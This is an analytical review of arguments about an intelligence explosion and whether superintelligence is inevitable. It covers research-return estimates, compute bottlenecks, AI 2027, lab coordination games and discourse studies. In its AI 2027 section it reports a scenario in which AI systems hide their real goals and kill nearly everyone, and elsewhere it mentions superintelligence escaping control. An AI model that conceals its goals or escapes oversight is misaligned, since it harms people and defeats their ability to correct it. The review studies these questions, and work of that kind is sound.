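*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates from several kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures cover only efficiency, meaning the same performance with less computation. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden raised their estimate to account for new capabilities, lowered it to account for the limited computing power available for experiments, and arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson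 give 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range.

As the table shows, that last range runs from a thousandfold gain in under two years to one that takes five centuries. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50 per cent. Their estimate rises to 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to 90 per cent if robots build the chips as well, because the r values of the separate loops add up. All these figures assume that people do nothing to slow the process. The three authors call their note rough, and the percentages are their own judgement.

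Newer estimates are somewhat higher. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate from these values that AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if there were no other bottleneck. But two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below 1, where progress slows.

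The calculation also depends on an assumption about the returns to adding researchers at any one time, which the value of r does not show. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to put these returns at 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect doubling the researchers to less than double the pace, since researchers duplicate one another's work. If it exactly doubled the pace, the same average r would make each doubling take 82 per cent as long as the last instead of 76 per cent, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

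The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses anyone whose useful work appeared elsewhere. Companies were also buying far more chips during the same years, and some improvements that seem to come from research may have been possible only because of the extra computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

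### Computing power, time and the difficulty of new ideas

An automated researcher needs chips both to run on and to test its ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the economists Whitfill and Wu, used data from AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a huge supply of researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers would add little without more chips.

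The disagreement is mainly about whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large models, computing power is much less of an obstacle. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and automated researchers might get better at it. More efficient software does not by itself remove the obstacle, because it reduces the computing power each experiment needs but makes frontier models larger in the same proportion. The objection remains open because the same data support opposite answers.

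Experiments also take time. In the simple model, with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the doubling time falls to three months after six doublings, a little over two years in. The longest training runs already take three months or more. If every gain needed a run that long, each run after that point would have to more than double efficiency to match the model's growth rate.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this limit mathematically. The models above treat improvement as continuous, but each AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord defines the generation time as the time taken by one round of this loop. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Capability then cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the finite gain from each round. A true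 singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

This rules out the literal singularity but leaves room for an explosion. Ord's example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord finds it plausible that AI would first shorten the loop, so that growth accelerates, then improve at a steady but very high rate, and finally level off at some physical or practical limit. Engineers can shorten the loop somewhat by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but how far they can take this is unknown.

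Some research tasks may also resist automation. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and the rest can't proceed without it, even infinitely fast AI can speed up research by at most ten times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this limit by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks depend on one another, adding a million automated programmers helps little if they must all wait for a person to choose the next experiment. The paper covers only this bottleneck and leaves out others, such as shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

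A more general objection is that ideas become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculated that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The effect is real, but r already includes it. When r is above 1, ideas are still becoming harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce is growing. The objection succeeds if r is below 1 or soon falls below it. Because no software can become infinitely efficient, r must eventually fall below 1, but none of the estimates show when.

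### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disputed the idea behind these models in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge built up over generations. In his view, no single person could design a machine more intelligent than a person, though a civilization might, and a machine would have to outperform that civilization to design a better one. This exposes a gap in Good's first step, which compares the machine with any individual, even though thousands of people work on a modern chip or AI model.

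Yudkowsky replied in the same year that chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to do science, so differences between brains matter a great deal. The newer models address Chollet's argument more directly, because they assume millions of automated researchers with access to the same books, tools and computers as human researchers, rather than one brilliant mind in isolation.

Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces tools that improve science, yet in his view scientific progress is roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in areas such as chess has improved only linearly. Thorstad argues that we should not expect an intelligence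 explosion if inputs must multiply to produce small gains in intelligence.

The comparison depends on the scale. Chess players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and Ord notes that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds by the same factor every year, so its improvement is linear in Elo but exponential in odds. A straight line on the Elo chart is therefore weak evidence for or against an explosion. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails.

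The r models avoid this difficulty by counting something definite, the number of automated researchers that a given number of chips can run. But they no longer describe intelligence, and Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". A very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, so a company could increase its automated workforce a thousandfold without a comparable increase in discoveries. If AI also becomes more capable, the models could equally underestimate progress.

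Thorstad's other main point is that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion, because it would require growth unlike anything in the historical record. He finds that Chalmers and Bostrom offer far too little evidence to meet that burden. This was a fair criticism of the arguments he examined. Davidson, Eth, Ho and Whitfill have since supplied numbers, but not enough to meet the burden fully. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested the equations on growth of a few per cent a year, well below the rates an explosion would produce.

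### AI 2027 and later revisions by its authors

The best-known attempt to put dates on an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help develop the next. By early 2026, its AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress by 50 per cent. In March 2027 the company has AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by September hundreds of thousands of copies of a newer model have made progress 50 times faster. The copies think fast enough to achieve even more, but they have to wait for computing power to run experiments. Superintelligence arrives around the end of the year.

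AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing China, and AI systems that have hidden their real goals kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down, switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power. AI 2027 describes 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for AGI and gives somewhat later median dates.

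Part of the supporting forecast extrapolated the length of software tasks that AI can complete, giving substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings on such a curve take only ten times as long as the first, and a pseudonymous critic, titotal (2025), complained that it reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. As with von Foerster's population formula, the forecast depended heavily on the choice of equation.

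In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because the group expected smaller gains from AI that automates only part of the research. In the spring of 2026, after a run of stronger models, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates earlier again, though not all the way back. They explained what had changed and why, which counts in their favour as forecasters. The revisions also show how far a date can move when one assumption about partial automation changes.

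### Measurements from 2026

AI companies now measure how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. A later measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, but it also found that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days.

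These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Chan and colleagues note that even a model that does well on benchmarks may raise productivity little in real use. They cite economic research from July 2026 on the threshold at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. They conclude that productivity gains had not reached that threshold, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. Measuring how close they are would require data that companies mostly keep private, including how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers.

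METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of its results, this length at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, AI would be able to do projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. However, METR's tasks take a person at most 16 hours, so much of that forecast is extrapolation. Completing longer tasks also does not necessarily make research faster. Ord notes that even an infinite task length would show only that AI is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

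METR has also tested speed directly. In a randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models they used are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026. The developers' mistake still matters because many claims about AI speeding up research rest on the impressions of people who use it. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where it helped most, and METR said this made the new results an unreliable measure of the real speed-up.

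## Whether the arguments make the outcome inevitable

If a measurement showed that AI was speeding up its own development, an intelligence explosion would be likely as long as companies kept building better models. Whether they have to keep building them depends on people, and can't be determined from an estimate of r. Some of those in charge have taken a position on it anyway. Fisher and Severini quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the future that technology would soon bring "unstoppable".

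### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call AGI or superintelligence inevitable may mean any of four things:

- It is possible, because no law of nature rules it out.
- It will happen on present trends, if people go on investing and working as they do now.
- No single actor can stop it, because if one company or country gave it up, another would build it.
- All actors together cannot stop it, even if every government and company tried.

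Only the claim about all actors together implies that the technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. The other three are weaker, and each can be true without the next. For example, a country that bans human cloning cannot stop another country from trying it, yet the world is not on course to clone people. The researchers who told O'Donovan and colleagues that AGI is inevitable could have meant any of the four claims.

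Chalmers argues that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. This supports the claim that superintelligence is possible. Fisher and Severini counter with the view, held by philosophers such as John Searle, that real intelligence may depend on biology. That objection is less relevant here now that AI has proved new theorems, because a system can do such work even if it understands nothing.

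Kurzweil's law is a claim about present trends. A trend in technology results from many people's decisions to invest, study and buy, so it cannot show what would happen if they decided differently. For example, world population stopped following von Foerster's curve when people chose to have smaller families.

Bostrom used surveys of experts rather than Kurzweil's curves. Fisher and Severini doubt that the surveys were independent evidence, because ideas about the singularity were common among AI researchers at the time and probably shaped their answers. The suspicion is reasonable, but Fisher and Severini do not show what the respondents had read or believed. They also point out that anyone certain of a transformation must assume three things: that a machine can be intelligent and people could recognise it, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that progress will stay exponential.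 If these assumptions were independent, someone 90 per cent sure of each should be only 73 per cent sure of all three.

The argument for an intelligence explosion is also conditional, because Chalmers made an exception for bans and other obstacles. A fast explosion would leave little time to intervene once it had begun. That is a reason to decide earlier whether to intervene, but it does not show that doing so is impossible. The prediction horizon argument is about what follows the arrival of a superhuman mind, so it gives no reason to expect one.

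A claim that superintelligence is inevitable should also include a date. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) complains that people who discuss AI risk tend to treat any pressure as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. Even if superintelligence is bound to arrive within a thousand years, people could still have centuries to prepare.

### The argument from competition

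People who think AI can't be stopped usually argue that if one group doesn't build it, another will. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, his article for the NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

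He applied the same reasoning to safety measures. He thought a machine with rules strict enough to make it safe would be less capable than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. If he was right, competition affects what kind of machine people build as well as whether they build one.

Competition is a good reason to think that no single company or country can prevent superintelligence by giving it up. Vinge's conclusion about all governments also assumes that they could not agree on a ban or could not enforce one, and he did not argue for that assumption. If governments agreed to inspect one another's data centres, a company that wanted to go ahead would have to hide from the inspectors or find a country outside the agreement. It might manage to do so, but that would depend on politics and policing as well as on the advantages of automation.

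Vinge thought people could make the singularity less harmful by choosing its starting conditions. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and compared the singularity to an avalanche, which a small push can start. He admitted, though, that people might not know which push was right.

Fisher and Severini think any account of singularity arguments should include competition alongside the intelligence explosion. They also reverse Vinge's reasoning, arguing that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. In their view, recognising how weak the case for certainty is would leave governments and companies more room to choose.

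Whether rivals should race also depends on what the winner gets. Grace compares several simple two-player games. Building a weapon uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In this ordinary arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. If p is that chance, the first player's average payoffs are as follows.

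| First player's choice | If the other player builds | If the other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the first player does better by building when p is below 45 per cent and by holding back when p is above 90 per cent. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other. At 50 per cent, the figure Grace uses, building reduces a player's loss from 10 units to 6 if the other player builds, but increases it from 0 to 1 if the other holds back.

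In the middle range, two players with the same goals and the same estimate of the danger may race or refrain depending on what each expects of the other. A player convinced that the other will build has a reason to build too. Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and the loss from human extinction would obviously be more than ten times the expense of a research programme. The game also assumes that both players agree about p, but real companies disagree about the risk. A company that puts it at 5 per cent would see an ordinary arms race, while one that puts it at 60 per cent would see a reason to wait.

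### A calculation with ten labs

One lab's restraint can look pointless when many others might still proceed. Suppose ten labs could each build a dangerous system, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one lab were certain to hold back, the chance would fall only to 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61 per cent.

Now suppose that the labs come to believe the system is inevitable, and each holds back with a probability of only 0.6. The chance that at least one proceeds rises to 1 − 0.6¹⁰, which is over 99 per cent. If one lab were certain to hold back, this chance would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with about four before. The belief has made the outcome almost certain and restraint by any one lab look more futile, so a believer could easily take the result as proof that the belief was right all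 along.

If an agreement binds all ten labs and they keep it with probability 0.7, the chance that any lab proceeds is 30 per cent. Without an agreement, each lab would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.965 to achieve the same result.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If each of the ten labs holds back with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one proceeds can be anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent, depending on how their choices are related. Labs read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and answer to some of the same investors and governments, so they may tend to choose alike. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that any would proceed would be 10 per cent. But a lab might also find the prize more tempting when its rivals had given up. If no two labs ever proceeded together, the chance that one would proceed would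 be 100 per cent.

Grace gives everyday examples of how people can make the same choice without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because nearly everyone can see that it is a bad idea. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they think such clothes look better, because it would seem odd. Researchers could similarly avoid building a type of AI if they came to see it as plainly dangerous to its builder, or as something that respectable people do not build.

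One lab's decision may also influence the rest. If its restraint raised the probability that each of the other nine labs would hold back from 0.9 to 0.95, the chance that at least one of them would proceed would fall from 61 per cent to 37. Labs delayed some models in 2026, so this is a practical possibility.

The calculation also assumes that each lab chooses only once, though labs would face the choice repeatedly. An agreement with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year would have an 83 per cent chance of breaking down within five years. It also would not restrain an eleventh lab. But a lab that proceeds may fail, and several years of delay could be valuable even if the agreement eventually collapsed. Finally, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how much belief in inevitability changes what a lab does.

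### Technological determinism and military competition

Historians argued about whether people control technology long before anyone applied the question to AGI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published an analysis of this view in 2015 and discussed it in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

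Dafoe describes how several writers from the 1960s to the 1980s, including Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul, treated technology almost as an agent that people served. A later generation of scholars studied particular inventions closely and instead found engineers and customers who argued, backed rival designs and often did not know what they were making. Many of these scholars concluded that technological determinism was a mistake.

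Dafoe thinks the two groups were looking at different scales. He imagines scientists who explain waves by the wind and stones thrown into the water. Another scientist notices that the water is highest when the moon is overhead but cannot say why. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern just because it has no known mechanism. Similarly, the choices of individual inventors may explain the shape of a bicycle without explaining why societies have come to use more energy and build taller buildings over thousands of years.

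Dafoe argues that "military–economic competition" forces people to adopt new technologies, whereas other scholars had said that technology merely opens a door. A group can ignore a new technology and may suffer no harm for a while. But if a rival adopts the technology and becomes richer or stronger, the group must eventually adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the rival.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Early in the Tokugawa period, which lasted about 250 years, the government brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years, Japan had overthrown the old order and begun to industrialise. Dafoe overstates the case when he says the country had forgotten how to make firearms, since farmers and regional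 lords kept guns throughout. But Japan had fallen far behind in weapons, and the sea had protected it from the consequences for two centuries.

The Japanese case supports the claim that one country cannot hold out indefinitely against stronger rivals. It is much weaker evidence that all countries together could not hold back, because Japan's rivals had never agreed to do so. Under a worldwide agreement on AI, no outside power could arrive with better weapons, although some members would be tempted to build them in secret.

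Dafoe's mechanism also requires the technology to strengthen whoever adopts it. If superintelligence escaped its builders' control, competition would give nobody a lasting reason to build it. But earlier systems could bring large profits and military advantages for years before then, and each step might benefit the company or country that took it.

Dafoe says that the pressure has eased in some ways, since military competition has declined a good deal and the world now shares much more of a common culture, though appeals to national security still move governments. He also answers critics who say that describing AGI as inevitable leaves citizens unable to imagine anything else. He argues that people who want to change history need to know accurately where they will meet resistance, so that they can direct their effort where it will have a lasting effect. Dafoe works for one of the companies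 competing to build AGI, which benefits if people think the competition is hard to stop, but he developed the theory years before he joined the company.

### The idle argument

Someone could accept that AGI will arrive and still have good reason to try to affect it. Ancient philosophers discussed the opposite view as the idle argument. In *On Fate*, Cicero gives the example of a sick man. The man is fated either to recover or not to recover, and whichever it is will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

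The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the conclusion that action makes no difference, because some events are fated only together with others. A sick man may be fated to recover because he calls a doctor, and an athlete cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. It is a mistake to infer from "this will happen" that it will happen whatever anyone does.

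Someone who reasons that AGI will arrive by 2035, so there is no point in trying to delay it, makes the same mistake. The forecast may be correct only because few people will try to delay AGI. The forecaster may even have assumed this, as a doctor may make a prognosis on the assumption that the patient will refuse treatment.

Chrysippus's answer shows that a true forecast does not make effort useless, but it does not show that effort will succeed. People know they cannot delay tomorrow's sunrise because they understand its causes, and human action is not among them. Human action is, however, among the causes of AI at every stage, from making chips to training models. Showing that effort is useless would therefore require evidence that every feasible combination of choices leads to the same result.

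### Expectations that bring about or prevent what people expect

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 as an initially false belief that people make true by acting on it. In his best-known example, which Jedlička (2026) retells in *Why do we need social singularity?*, customers of a sound bank come to believe that it will fail, so they all withdraw their money and the bank fails.

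AGI resembles the bank only in part, because withdrawals alone can ruin a bank, while investment can produce AGI only if AGI is possible. Even if it is, a historian could show that belief hastened its arrival only with evidence that investors would have spent less without that belief, since profits from ordinary AI products could also explain the spending.

Expecting an event can also help prevent it. If a warning persuades people to avert a disaster, the warning may later look foolish because the disaster never happened. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued in August 2026 that the technological singularity could be prevented in this way. He calls the proposed mechanism a "social singularity", a break in social life that comes from expecting a technological singularity and is large enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. This break could come first,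 and the technological singularity might then never happen.

Jedlička argues that people respond to what they think AI means for them, which may differ from its actual effects. Under the right political conditions, he argues, shared interpretations turn into organised action that changes laws, investment or working conditions, and so changes how the technology develops. He compares this with the reception of Karl Marx's predictions, which gave socialist movements a programme and their opponents something to organise against. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to spoil training data and the Hollywood writers' campaign for rules on AI in 2023.

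The upheaval could help or hinder AI's expansion. Jedlička imagines a bloc of companies, workers and suppliers that depend on AI and defend its expansion, opposed by a movement of people who have lost jobs or independence. Resistance might slow or stop AI, or it might fail and leave the companies stronger. Jedlička expects the outcome to differ between countries because their institutions differ.

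The paper usefully corrects forecasts that treat the public as passive, including the accounts of gradual human disempowerment that Jedlička criticises. It gives no way to tell in advance how large a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, or which side will win, and Jedlička acknowledges that the framework is not a complete predictive model. His historical examples also vary in what they show. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, organised quickly, but mechanised weaving spread anyway.

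The paper also contains little about a tension between its two kinds of expectation. People who think superintelligence is dangerous but preventable have a reason to resist it, while those who think the danger is inevitable have a reason to negotiate for protection or prepare for the worst, but not to try to stop it. A warning is therefore more likely to help prevent the outcome it predicts if that outcome is not presented as inevitable.

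### Technologies that people held back

Historical evidence is most relevant to the question of whether people can refuse a valuable technology. Grace lists more than a dozen cases in which people slowed or avoided one out of caution or ethical concern. In the 1970s, biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under guidelines. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost nobody has pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, despite little explicit coordination between countries. When a scientist in China did edit the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

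Grace's list disproves the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. It cannot show how often they refrain, because she was looking for cases of restraint. The cases also differ in how tempting the technology was. A cloned child would take decades to benefit a country, if it ever did, and Grace wonders whether some weapons on her list are not very useful.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which someone could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three possible cases. One is geoengineering by reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even research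 into it. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which US safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. Researchers did not do this for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route, although earlier trials might have saved many thousands of lives.

The nuclear case shows how restraint can reinforce itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a roughly constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged construction even where it was legal. Limits on selling AI might slow its development in a similar way, but a company can improve a model without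 selling it.

Geoengineering also shows that norms can be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Governments have sometimes broken bans they had signed. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after agreeing to give up such weapons.

AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to doubt its cases is uncertainty about who would have gained. An AI company can charge its users, but a company that builds a nuclear plant cannot charge everyone who benefits from the cleaner air. A commenter in the forum discussion *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, which will make it harder for politicians to support strict rules. These points are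 a strong reply to the nuclear comparison. Opponents of geoengineering acted when there was hardly any research to stop, whereas AI already has paying customers and many researchers have built their careers on it.

AI development is also harder to monitor than nuclear power. A reactor under construction is easy to see, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. The consequences of a single failure could also be much worse. Opponents of nuclear power can regard a world with half as many reactors as a partial success, but AI Impacts points out that the same degree of restraint would not be enough if one superintelligent system can endanger everyone.

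AI models are cheap to use, and those whose files are public are cheap to copy, but training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could count those chips and inspect the places that hold large numbers of them, which would be easier than finding a small laboratory that works on viruses. But the software improvements that could drive an intelligence explosion also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Inspectors who could enforce a limit today might therefore have to search far smaller sites a few years later.

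## What analyses of published texts show

A weak argument for inevitability can still be influential if enough people repeat it. Researchers use discourse analysis to find out who repeats it and in what form. They answer the same questions (the coding scheme) about every text in a chosen set and look for patterns in the answers.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used this method in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic papers on the risk that AI could escape human control or end humanity. They searched two databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and got 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. Based on the abstracts, they kept 110 for close reading and later dropped 29, which left 81. At least two of them read each paper with a shared coding sheet to find out how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and which material and political conditions it discussed.

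A second reader can catch the first reader's mistakes, but the percentage of texts on which they agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If two readers each labelled 80 per cent of the texts "inevitable" at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two readers who used the labels in those proportions agreed on 90 per cent of the texts, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Even a high kappa does not prove that a reading is right, since two people with the same training may share a bias.

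Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found in some of them "an almost messianic confidence" that AI would come to equal or surpass the human mind. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on, and the reviewers infer that the field sees technology as developing by itself. The omission is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because a philosopher who asks whether a superintelligence would have rights may leave out chip factories as irrelevant to the question. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers, although the reviewers note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate.

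### Sociotechnical imaginaries and national AI strategies

Many of these studies use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared picture of a desirable or feared future that guides how people fund, build and govern a technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed" visions. To identify one, an analyst therefore needs evidence that many people share the vision and that institutions support it, as well as a text that describes it.

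Government AI strategies matter because governments can fund the futures they describe. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) analysed 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, dated between 2017 and 2021, and found the same story in all four countries. Officials present AI as a historic revolution, warn that falling behind would endanger prosperity and security, admit that the outcome is uncertain, and offer to lead the country through the change. Germany's high-tech strategy, for example, warns that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow".

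The four governments had different plans for AI. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethics, France emphasised a humanist mission in areas such as medicine and clean transport, and the United States emphasised free enterprise. China wanted AI to help maintain social stability, partly by detecting changes in the public's psychology.

Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that all four governments portray AI as inevitable, but the passages they quote support a weaker claim. The US Department of Defense warned of the consequences of "failure to adopt AI", which makes sense only if the country could fail to adopt it. Officials seem to have meant that AI would advance somewhere whatever their own country did, so no single actor could stop it. Bareis and Katzenbach acknowledge the tension, writing that if technology really were an overwhelming force, it would be hard to see what leaders had left to decide.

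The choice of documents also favours their conclusion, because a government that expects little from AI is unlikely to publish a strategy for it. All the documents predate ChatGPT, and they mostly concern AI in industry, public services and defence. They show how officials promoted AI around 2018 but reveal little about belief in superintelligence.

Bareis and Katzenbach also describe how such promises might become self-fulfilling through what they call lock-in. Once a government has announced and funded a goal, companies and voters expect results, and giving up becomes embarrassing. Showing that this happened would require following the budgets and finding projects that governments continued because of their promises.

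### Three manifestos on the future of AI

*The Stories We Govern By*, by Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev, examines texts that deal more directly with AI's long-term future. It compares one text from each of three camps on four dimensions. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents those who want faster progress. The research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, represents critics of AI's present harms.

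| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Human extinction if superintelligence has the wrong goals | Growing abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI companies are not taking the danger seriously | Markets and ambition, with entrepreneurs in the lead | Solidarity and shared decisions, with pay for people who take part in research |
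| Role of science and technology | A danger once AI takes over research | The solution to every material problem | A political matter, in which not building something may be best |
| Determinism or agency | Disaster is almost certain without a worldwide halt | Free markets lead to prosperity, and regulation gets in the way | AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as predetermined unless people adopt its remedy, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. But if people can change the future by adopting a remedy, it is not predetermined. MIRI calls for a halt to AI development and an international "off switch", which assumes that governments can choose. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for action but still call its account "explicitly fatalistic".

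The other two texts also leave room for choice. Andreessen attacks regulators, which would be pointless if he thought they could not slow AI down. DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that it does not imagine AI as inevitable. By their standard, almost any warning would count as deterministic, including their own warning that deterministic stories will limit policy unless governments become more pragmatic, so the coding question does little to distinguish one text from another.

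Their claim about narrowing is better supported. MIRI presents a halt as the only adequate response and Andreessen treats most regulation as harmful, so a reader who accepted either view would dismiss many policies in between. However, anyone who argues for a policy argues against some alternatives, with or without a belief in inevitability.

One text also cannot represent a whole camp. Many people who worry about extinction favour safety tests or limits on the largest models rather than a complete halt. Readers can disagree even about a single author. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that Bostrom considers AGI unavoidable, while Fisher and Severini find that he makes only a conditional forecast.

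### Larger collections and looser categories

Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024), in *AI as “Unstoppable” and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, analysed more than 1,200 items, including company statements, scholarly papers, policy briefs and media reports. They report that both supporters and critics call AI "unstoppable", and that people in the industry often add that an enemy country will build it if they don't. Their conference abstract does not give the number of items that make either claim or explain how the team chose and coded them, so readers can learn little from it about how common the claims are. They also conclude that such talk limits people's imagination, which they could test only by studying the people who hear it.

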